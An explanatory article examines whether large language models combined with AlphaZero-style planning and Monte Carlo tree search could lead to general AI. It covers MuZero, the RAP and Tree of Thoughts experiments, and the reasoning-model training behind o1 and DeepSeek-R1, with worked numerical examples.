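# Whether Large Language Models with Planning and Tree Search Can Lead to General AI

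## The proposal and the parts of a planning system

Large language models write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. AlphaZero, a program that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level by looking ahead through many possible continuations before each move. One proposal for building general AI is to run AlphaZero's kind of search on top of a large language model. In the February 2024 podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, the host Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether language models had a path to "this tree search kind of thing on top of them". Hassabis called it "a super promising direction" and said that large models which predict the world more and more reliably were necessary for general AI but probably not enough. His laboratory was working on adding planning mechanisms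 like AlphaZero's, which would use the model to make concrete plans for reaching goals.

Two years later, Hassabis's view had changed little. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), an essay for the tenth anniversary of DeepMind's most famous Go match, he expected general AI to depend on combining the world models in Gemini (Google's family of large models), the search and planning techniques of DeepMind's Go programs, and specialised tools that the system can call.

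There are several alternatives to the proposal. Some researchers expect that training a language model to reason at length will make a separate search unnecessary. Others think that planning needs a different kind of world model, or that language models should pass planning problems to exact planners and programs. All of these approaches use terms from game-playing programs, where the terms are easiest to learn.

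### The parts

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Its makers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. LLMs are one kind of foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced that term for any model that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The data can also be images, video or code.

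General AI, or AGI, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reported in October 2026 that Hassabis himself defines it as having all of the brain's capabilities. A planner that beats every human at only one kind of problem does not meet this standard.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A state is the situation at a given moment, such as the stones on a Go board and whose turn it is. An action is something the program can do in that state, such as placing a stone. A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A policy, also called the prior, takes a state and proposes actions, with a number for how promising each one looks before any search. A value function is a learned estimate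 of how well things will go from a given state. During search, the program uses these parts to try actions inside the world model, follow the promising ones some way ahead, and estimate the value of the states it reaches before choosing an action in the real world. The possibilities branch like a tree because each action leads to further possible actions.

| Part | In AlphaZero | In the proposal |
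|---|---|---|
| World model | The rules of the game, as exact code | A large model's prediction of what an action leads to |
| Policy | A network's probability for each legal move | Actions that the large model suggests |
| Value function | The same network's estimate of the final result | A learned judge of states or plans |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | Monte Carlo tree search or a relative of it |

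*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the division of labour between search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function imitates how human players look ahead in their heads, and an evaluation function gives each position a numerical score. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design. Its search was a form of minimax, which tries all the moves as far ahead as it can and assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. In Go, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, did much better. It samples the possibilities and deliberately leaves some moves out. Plaat, who had grown up with minimax, describes the success of MCTS as a shock to researchers of his generation.

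Early versions of MCTS judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, rough moves and averaging the results, which is why the name refers to the Monte Carlo casino. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, still used some of these playouts, alongside a neural network that estimated who would win and another that proposed moves after learning from human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped both the playouts and the human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play, used a single network to propose moves (policy) and estimate who would win (value), and won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess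 and shogi with almost no retuning.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

The program builds a tree with the current position at its root. Each branch is a move that leads to a new position. For every branch, the program stores three numbers: the prior probability P that the policy gave the move, the number of visits N so far, and the average value Q of the positions found below it. One trip through the tree is called a simulation and has four steps.

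1. Select. From the root the program gives each move a score, follows the move with the highest score, and repeats this in the next position until it comes to a position that it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree. The rules of the game determine exactly what the position looks like and which moves are legal in it.
3. Evaluate. It runs the neural network once on the new position. The network returns a probability for each move, which becomes P on the new branches, and a single number that estimates the final result.
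4. Back up. It carries this number back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average Q shifts to take in the new estimate, always from the point of view of the player who made the move.

The program then starts again at the root, with slightly different numbers. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during training, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600.

Everything hangs on the score in the selection step:

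score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits of this move)

Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves to which the policy gives a high prior but which the search has hardly tried. The bonus shrinks each time the program visits the move. It also grows with the square root of the total visit count, so it rises slowly while the program visits other moves. A low prior therefore delays a move but does not rule it out permanently. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

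In one example, a search has run 15 simulations from a position with three possible moves. Values range from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and c is 1.5. The square root of 15 is about 3.87.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

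The next simulation follows move B, although the policy gave A twice the probability. The three bonuses are now almost equal, because earlier simulations of A have removed most of its initial advantage. The moves differ mainly in Q, the search's current estimate of each move's value.

Suppose this next simulation finds a strong reply to B, and the network values the resulting position at only 0.10. B's average drops from 0.55 to 0.46, and its score drops to 0.76. A's score rises slightly to 0.78, so the simulation after that goes back to A.

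The score only determines which move the search explores next. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits, which would still have been A if the search above had stopped at 15 simulations. This is sensible because an average over four visits can be a fluke, while a move collects hundreds of visits only if its score stays high over repeated simulations.

Averaging also helps when a program's value function is imperfect. Minimax passes a single extreme estimate up to the root, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero preprint that the network's errors tend to cancel out when MCTS averages over a large subtree. But this requires some estimates to be too high and others too low. If the network misjudges every position in the subtree in the same way, the average is as wrong as the individual estimates.

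A good policy also greatly reduces how much a search has to examine. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports 1,000 games of chess between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. This thousandfold difference shows how selective a search can be and still win, but it does not measure a saving in computation, because the programs ran on different kinds of hardware and a pass through a neural network takes far more computation than a hand-written evaluation.

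### How search results train the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns from the results of the search that it guides. When people talk about doing for language what AlphaZero did for Go, they most often have this loop in mind.

The program plays against itself and runs a full search before every move. For each position it keeps two records: the share of visits that each move received, and, once the game is over, who won. These become the training targets. The adjustment to the network reduces the quantity

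(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the result that the network predicted and z the real one (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), so the first term punishes bad predictions of the outcome. In the second term p stands for the policy's probabilities and π for the search's visit shares, and the sum runs over the moves. It is smallest when the two agree.

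In the example, if 800 simulations ended with 200 visits for A, 580 for B and 20 for C, the visit shares would be 0.25, 0.725 and 0.025. Training then moves the policy's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards those shares. The next time a similar position comes up, the policy favours B from the start, and the search can spend its simulations further down the tree. A better policy strengthens the search, which then produces better training targets. In its announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind (2017) wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher".

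The phrase is slightly overstated. The search improves on the policy because it uses the game's rules, which come from outside the network and also determine the result of every finished game. Without that outside check, the loop could just as easily amplify the network's mistakes.

AlphaGo Zero took only 36 hours of training to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on records of human games. This network was better at predicting the moves of human professionals but was a much weaker player, and the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours. An LLM is also first trained to imitate humans, using their writing instead of their games, which is one reason the AlphaZero recipe appeals to people who want LLMs to go beyond their data.

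### MuZero: a world model that the program learns

AlphaZero was given the rules of the game as its world model. In most situations outside board games nobody can write down the rules, so the proposal would fail if search depended on having them. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, removed some of that dependence. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out that AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, list the available moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned network for all three.

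The network has three components. A representation function turns what the program observes (a Go board, or recent frames from a video game) into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs as before, except that each step down the tree calls the dynamics function instead of updating a real position.

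MuZero's hidden states do not have to resemble Go boards. During training, the program takes a stretch of a real game, runs its model forward through the same actions for five steps, and adjusts all three components until the predicted rewards, values and policies match what happened in the game and what the search recommended. Because the model is trained only on these predictions, it can ignore any feature of the world that does not affect them, and so it predicts only what matters for choosing an action. An LLM instead learns about the world by predicting text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular decision.

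MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games, where planning with learned models had previously done poorly. Searching during play helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the learned model still worked well in ten-second searches, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, and it matched the performance of AlphaZero's perfect model throughout. In Atari, the gains were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well there even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate, and they suggest that by the end of training the policy had already learned what search could add. Both explanations are also relevant when the model is an LLM.

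MuZero's search did not use the game's rules, but MuZero still relied on the real game. The game returned the correct outcome of every move, scored every result and supplied the list of legal moves for the current position. MuZero could also play as often as needed, and the main Atari result took 20 billion frames of experience. Its dynamics function was deterministic, predicting one outcome for each action, and the paper left chance events to future work.

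A language model can fill the roles in the table above, at least where its training material covers an exact and closed domain. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model pre-trained on material about chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting row), Connect Four and Hex. The model supplied both the next positions and their values to MCTS, with no calls to a game engine. Search made it considerably stronger, and in chess it reached grandmaster level with a search budget closer to a human player's. The model was also trained to write out a search tree as text and choose from it, without an outside program controlling the search. Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that the latest Gemini models, which are general-purpose systems, use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he did not say which ones.

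### What the search adds

Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributes in Go. In an internal tournament, they entered both the fully trained AlphaGo Zero, with five seconds a move, and the bare network, which played the move with the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
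| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network with search | 5,185 |

The network alone, without looking any moves ahead, played at about the level of a program that had beaten a professional. Adding search raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap implies odds of more than 100,000 to one in favor of the version with search. No match could confirm those exact odds, but search clearly made the program much stronger.

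The bare network ran once for each move, while the searching player ran it thousands of times, so the figures don't show whether another use of the same computation would have done as well. But they also understate how much search contributed. Every policy target used to train the bare network came from a search, so its 3,055 points are partly due to search.

### What Go supplies and the world does not

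AlphaGo Zero used very little human knowledge of Go, and Silver and colleagues listed what they did give it. Most of the list covers three things.

Go has exact rules, so a search can look twenty moves ahead without any error about the resulting board position. Nobody has such rules for a business negotiation, a laboratory experiment or a piece of software with real users, so a search there has to rely on predictions. MuZero is evidence that a learned predictor can be good enough, but it learned from a game that it could replay millions of times.

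Go has an exact win condition. After both players pass, the program counts the points to determine the winner. The value function and the rest of the training loop depend on that result. When Patel pressed him on this in the same interview, Hassabis agreed that a reward is extremely easy to specify in a game and can be a lot harder to specify in the real world, though he thought there was usually some way to state the goal of a scientific problem. The goal is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, which helps explain why Hassabis calls DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo.

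Go has at most 362 legal moves, counting the pass. AlphaZero's encoding allowed for 4,672 moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi, most of them illegal in any given position. For a system that acts through language, an action may be a whole sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, the number of possible strings just 20 pieces long has 94 digits. No search can include them all as branches, so the policy has to pick a handful in advance, and the search cannot consider a sentence that the language model never proposes. In Go, by contrast, the search can still try a move with a poor prior later, and during training AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the root to give every move a chance.

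Few people doubt that AlphaZero's method works where all three conditions hold. They disagree about what could replace those conditions. A large model may be able to predict consequences, judge results and propose actions well enough for a search to rely on, or something else may have to do one or more of these jobs.

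## The case for a large model with search on top

Supporters believe that a large model, trained on what people have already written, drawn and filmed, can provide most of what the rules of Go provided for AlphaZero. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, have argued for this in interviews. Both have a stake in the idea because their laboratory built AlphaZero, but experiments by other researchers are relevant to several of their arguments.

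### Starting from human knowledge

Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that he thought by far the quickest and most plausible way to general AI was to use the knowledge that people had already collected, for instance on the web. He saw no theoretical reason why a system could not start from nothing instead, and said that some people at Google DeepMind were pursuing this. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games and done better than its predecessor, which used them.

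A program can start learning Go from random play, because even random games eventually end with a winner. By contrast, a program that typed random characters would almost never produce working software or a correct proof, so it would almost never earn a reward. A model trained on human writing starts with suggestions that are at least sensible, which supply what AlphaZero calls the prior.

The proposal also needs the model to predict the results of actions. Hassabis was encouraged on this point by how much LLMs had learned. Five years earlier, he would have expected a system to need another algorithmic breakthrough before it could form concepts and abstractions, but LLMs seemed to learn them implicitly. He guessed that language contains more information about the physical world than linguists had assumed, and that the people who rate a model's answers during training pass on some of their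 own experience of that world. He gave no measurements to support either guess.

### Better models need less search

Patel objected that this kind of search takes a lot of computation, because the program has to run a large network at every node of the tree. Hassabis answered that in chess, an engine like Deep Blue may look at millions of moves for each decision, AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at only a few hundred moves. He attributed this to how well each player models the game. Deep Blue had little more than hand-written rules of thumb, while a grandmaster has a rich and accurate picture of what matters in a position. So a better model should make the same amount of search more effective.

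The comparison is suggestive, but the three players differ in much more than their models. AlphaZero also plays far better than any grandmaster, so the human's few hundred moves produce weaker play.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports a more controlled test with Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. On the largest board, he let a selection of snapshots search with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. More training and more search both made a player stronger, and one could replace the other. With ten times as much computation in training, a player needed about one-fifteenth as much in search to reach the same strength, down to a minimum of one node.

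A player that needs 225 units of compute to search for each move would play equally well with 15 units if it had ten times more training, and with 1 unit if it had a hundred times more. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

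The exchange rate also implies a rough rule for where to spend money. Let T be the cost of training and S the cost of all the searches the player will ever run. Ten times more training changes the total from T + S to 10T + S/15, which saves money only if S is more than about 9.6 times T. On these figures, a developer should train more when a system will answer huge numbers of routine questions, and search more when it will face a few hard ones. Scientific research, where supporters of the proposal have the highest hopes for search, looks like the second case.

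The figure of 15 should not be applied to language models. Jones's largest network had eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and a single graphics card could train a player to perfect 9×9 play in under three hours. Hex also has exact rules, and every game has a definite winner. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relationship between training and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but it relies on Jones for the trade-off between training and search.

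His result supports Hassabis's claim that a better model needs less search. It is also awkward for the proposal, because enough training made search unnecessary at a fixed level of skill. MuZero's Atari results pointed the same way.

### Search as a source of new ideas

Legg argued to Patel in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that training on human data cannot take a system beyond that data, however cheap the training becomes. His example was the most famous move in computer Go, AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move was so strange that commentators first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. According to Legg, the move did not come from the human games in AlphaGo's training; the program rated it unlikely but plausible, then found by searching that it was very good.

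Legg said language models were "world models of a kind", but that they mimicked and blended what people had already produced. For example, they could write Harry Potter in the style of a Kanye West rap. Finding something that is not a blend requires searching a space of possibilities, and he did not expect systems to go truly beyond their training data until they had a powerful search process. He was talking about the models of 2023, which mostly answered without long deliberation.

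AlphaZero's exploration bonus can lead a search to such a move, but a language model has to generate an unlikely idea before the search can try it. If a model would generate a particular idea once in a thousand attempts, and the search samples five ideas at each node, the idea will turn up at about one node in 200. The search then has to identify the idea as good, which it could do in Go because it had a well-trained estimate of who would win.

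In his March 2026 anniversary essay, Hassabis called Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box. But he wrote that true invention would require more than finding a new strategy within an existing game, as AlphaGo did. A system would have to invent a game as deep as Go.

Legg wants to use the same method for ethical decisions. He compared taking a language model's first answer to a person blurting out the first thing that comes to mind. Further training can improve that first answer, but he doubted that training would ever make it robust. He would rather have the system list its options, predict what each would lead to, and judge the outcomes against its values. Patel replied that people usually worry about a system that foresees the effects of its actions perfectly well but cares about the wrong ones. Legg agreed that people would also have to convey which values the system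 should follow. Search cannot help with that, because it looks for the options that score highest, whatever goal the scores express.

### How the parts fit together

Neither founder described a design, but *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) outlines one called LAW, after the three kinds of model in its title. The paper first describes the problems with having an LLM simply write out a plan. The LLM lists actions without tracking the situation after each one, so a later action may be impossible. It does not simulate future states, has no reward to guide it, and has no way to divide its effort between the best plan so far and untried plans.

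Hu and Shu's remedy is to put the LLM inside a structure made up of a world model and an agent model. The agent model contains the world model and adds a goal, a method of planning, and beliefs about the current state. For example, a household robot asked for a cup cannot see into every cupboard, so it has to plan from a belief about where the cup probably is. Hu and Shu call the LLM the backend because, with suitable instructions, it can play any or all of these parts.

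AlphaZero did not need beliefs, because both players in Go see the whole board. It could also treat its opponent as another copy of itself. A system that works among people has to predict what they want and believe, so Hu and Shu allow the agent model to include models of other agents.

They acknowledge that text has weaknesses as a medium. Describing every small difference between two leaves may take a long paragraph, while a picture shows them at once. They therefore imagine a world model with several levels, which would plan a task in abstract terms and use images or video only where the details of movement matter. They also leave open whether a model that works entirely in lists of numbers, without words or symbols, could do as well.

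### One problem, step by step

Hu had already helped to build a working example. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presented RAP (Reasoning via Planning), a method that runs Monte Carlo tree search with a single LLM in several roles. One of the paper's tests was Blocksworld, an old planning exercise in which a hand rearranges blocks. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it.

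In one sample problem, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block stands on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four moves: lift yellow off orange, put it on the table, pick up orange, and stack it on red.

Ordinary code works out from the rules that only two moves are legal at the start, lifting red off blue and lifting yellow off orange. To rate them, the program shows the LLM a few solved problems followed by the current one, and reads off the probability the LLM gives each move as the next line of the plan. If the search follows "lift yellow off orange", the program prompts the LLM with the state and the move to predict what changes. The LLM should predict that the hand now holds the yellow block and that nothing is on top of the orange one, and the program updates its description of the state. Code then compares the new state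 with the goal and adds a reward for each goal condition the state meets, with a very large reward for a complete solution.

From each new state the program plays on to the end, always taking the move with the best immediate score, much as the early versions of MCTS did. RAP has no trained value function that could replace these playouts. The program carries the rewards back up the path, where they become the values Q, and starts the next round from the top. To choose between moves that it has already tried, it uses an older relative of AlphaZero's formula:

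score = Q + w × √(ln(visits to this state) / visits to this move)

The following numbers are invented, and w = 0.5. The hand is holding the yellow block, and the search has passed through this state eight times.

| Move | Visits | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack yellow on red | 5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Put yellow on the table | 2 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Put yellow back on orange | 1 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

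The search has spent most of its visits on stacking yellow on red, which gets yellow out of the way but covers the block that orange has to stand on. The bonus now leads the search to try putting yellow on the table instead. From there the playout picks up orange, stacks it on red and collects the large reward. Hao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the search began with the same mistake as the unaided LLM and then found a plan that avoided it. At the end, RAP usually returns the highest-reward path it has found, whereas AlphaZero plays the most-visited move.

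Blocksworld has unusually few legal moves. When Hao and colleagues applied RAP to school mathematics, they had to rely more on the LLM.

| Part | Blocksworld | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| State | A description of where the blocks are | The quantities worked out so far |
| Possible actions | Code lists the legal moves | The LLM writes several possible sub-questions |
| Next state | The LLM predicts what the move changes | The LLM answers the sub-question |
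| Score | The LLM's probability for the move, plus a coded count of goals met | The LLM's opinion of the sub-question, plus how often its repeated answers agree |

RAP searches as AlphaZero does, but unlike AlphaZero it does not train its model on what the search finds, so it starts every problem with the same LLM. In 2024 Hassabis told Patel that he was very optimistic about this kind of training, in which systems would play against each other or converse to produce new training data. He added that making such data go beyond what a model already knows would take "a whole science", which was still at an early stage.

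### What counts as a step

In Go, each step down the search tree is one move. The designer of a search on a language model has to choose the size of a step, and that choice changes what the search can do.

The smallest step is a token, the short piece of text that an LLM predicts at one time. The model gives a probability for every possible token, as AlphaZero's policy does for every move, and the next state is certain because it is the same text with one more token at the end. But a 200-token answer needs a tree 200 levels deep, and an early fragment such as "First, take the" contains too little of the plan to judge whether it is good.

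A sentence or a line of working is easier to judge than a single token. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, calls each such step a thought and varies its size with the task: one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, one word in a crossword, a short outline for a piece of writing. The drawback is that when the model proposes a handful of sentences, several may express the same idea in different words.

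When each step is an action, as in Blocksworld, different wordings of the same move lead to the same state, and the tree for the problem above is only four levels deep. But the model must now predict how each action changes the world, and it can get this wrong. An error near the top of the tree makes everything below it unreliable. Token-by-token search avoids this problem only because it predicts nothing except text.

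### What the first experiments found

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on LLaMA-33B, a freely available model much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. For comparison, they had both models write out a plan step by step without search, a technique called chain of thought. The table shows the share of Blocksworld problems each method solved, by the length of the shortest plan.

| Method | 2 moves (30 problems) | 4 moves (57) | 6 moves (114) |
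|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Overall, the weaker model with search solved 64% of the problems, a third more than GPT-4 without search. Its lead came from the shorter problems, and the two were about level on six-move problems. With a stronger model, Llama-2 70B, and a larger set of problems, RAP solved 51%, compared with 5% for chain of thought. RAP's success rate again fell as the problems got longer, to 9% on those that needed twelve moves.

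Much of the gain depended on code that counted the goals. When Hao and colleagues removed it and scored moves only by the LLM's probabilities, success in one comparison fell from 88% to 46%. When they used only the LLM's own verdict on whether each step was correct, success was 14%. Code also listed the legal moves. The Blocksworld results therefore show that an LLM can serve as the world model and the policy in a small domain with exact rules, but the system relied heavily on outside code to judge the moves.

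In school mathematics, where the LLM judged its own steps, search helped less. RAP answered 48.6% of the questions correctly with ten rounds of search, compared with 46.8% for sampling ten separate chains of thought and taking the most common answer. Taking a vote among RAP's own answers raised its score to 51.6%.

*Tree of Thoughts*, from the same month, reported the best-known result of this line of work. Its main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10), then 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6), then 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, GPT-4 proposed several next equations and labelled each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best candidates and continued from those.

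On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain of thought and 74% with tree search. About 60% of the chains had already gone wrong in their first equation, and a chain can't go back to correct a mistake. Under a more generous measure, which counts a game as solved if any one of 100 chains is correct, chain of thought reached 49%. The search also took a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that it used about 70 nodes per game and four model calls per node, or about 280 calls per game.

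The results on the two other tasks were less clear-cut. In small crosswords, the search filled in 60% of the words correctly, against 16% for chain of thought, and completed 4 of 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words because they were rare or obsolete, and the search then abandoned the right branch. When Yao and colleagues switched this pruning off, the search came across the solutions to three puzzles it had missed before, although it did worse overall. In a creative writing task, GPT-4 scored the texts from the tree search at 7.56 out of 10 for coherence and the chain-of-thought texts at 6.93. Plain first drafts that the model revised without tree search scored 7.67.

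These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how much current models would gain. Researchers are still working on the method. For example, *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), a general framework for building such reasoning schemes, again includes a tree search for the Game of 24.

### Hassabis's position in 2026

In August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its operations, including the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as part of a major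 restructuring after delayed models and several prominent departures. Hassabis's statements from earlier in the year are therefore a better guide to his own thinking than to what Google will build next.

By May 2026 Hassabis was considering a search with visual steps. He told Semafor that he could imagine a system planning "not in text tokens but in visuals", as people do, and that this would almost certainly be necessary. Each node would then hold a predicted scene instead of a description, which is close to the lower level of Hu and Shu's world model. The search would also need more computation, because video takes far more to generate than a sentence.

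Hassabis has become a little less definite about whether large models will be enough on their own. In 2024 he bet that they probably would not be. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that he was sure general AI would need large foundation models, and he rejected the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He was unsure only whether they would be "a key component or the only component". He still leaned towards thinking that one or two more big breakthroughs would be necessary, and he named systems that join neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search as a possible ingredient, but he said it remained to be seen whether methods like AlphaZero's would carry over from games to the messy real world.

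## The case that reasoning training makes a separate search unnecessary

In September 2024, about a year after Legg argued for search, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one isn't working. If a model can do all this in its own text, it is already searching, and an outside program that manages a tree may add little.

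On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, averaged 12%. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI did not describe the training algorithm, and it hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders had to infer how the model worked. *o1 a technical primer*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, includes the description "implicit search via chain of thought trained by RL". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it built a comparable model. Most of the public evidence on this question comes from that model and later open ones.

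### Search written out as text

In the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a reasoning model might begin with 13 + 9 = 22, which leaves 4, 10 and 22. It tries 22 + 10 − 4 and gets 28, tries 22 − 10 + 4 and gets 16, writes that this approach isn't working, and returns to the original numbers. Then it tries 13 − 9 = 4 and soon reaches the solution.

*Tree of Thoughts* divided this work between GPT-4 and an outside program, but here the model does all of it in a single text. It acts as the policy when it proposes 13 + 9 and as the world model when it works out which numbers remain. When it says that the branch is not leading to a solution, it gives a rough value estimate, and when it returns to the start, it makes the decision to switch branches that the program made before.

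When a reasoning model's attempt fails, it stays in the text, where the model can use it, whereas Monte Carlo tree search keeps little more from a failed branch than a lower average value and a higher visit count. The model can also vary how long it reasons. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

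However, a chain of thought has no equivalent of AlphaZero's exploration bonus, which eventually makes the search try neglected moves. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model's long chains sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning.

### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check each answer. DeepSeek's version has four steps.

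1. Sample. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. Check. Code compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs a submitted program against test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. Compare. Each answer receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. Adjust. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

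The advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

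In the last step, training multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A limit on this ratio stops a single batch from changing the model too much, and a small penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself. The procedure uses no tree and no value function. PPO, an older method, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer will turn out. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average instead.

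The reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces the whole text of a correct chain, including any false start that the model abandoned. Suppose the base model (the LLM before this training) occasionally writes "wait, let me check that" and then fixes an error. If chains with such a check end correctly more often than chains without one, training makes checks more common, without anyone having to define what a check is or mark where one belongs.

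DeepSeek tested this in a nearly pure form with R1-Zero, which had no human examples of reasoning to imitate. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer throughout training. At one stage, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In a sample from that period, the output breaks off partway through some algebra, mentions an "aha moment" and restarts from the original equation. The released model, R1, had further stages of training, including on reasoning that people had edited for readability, and scored 79.8%.

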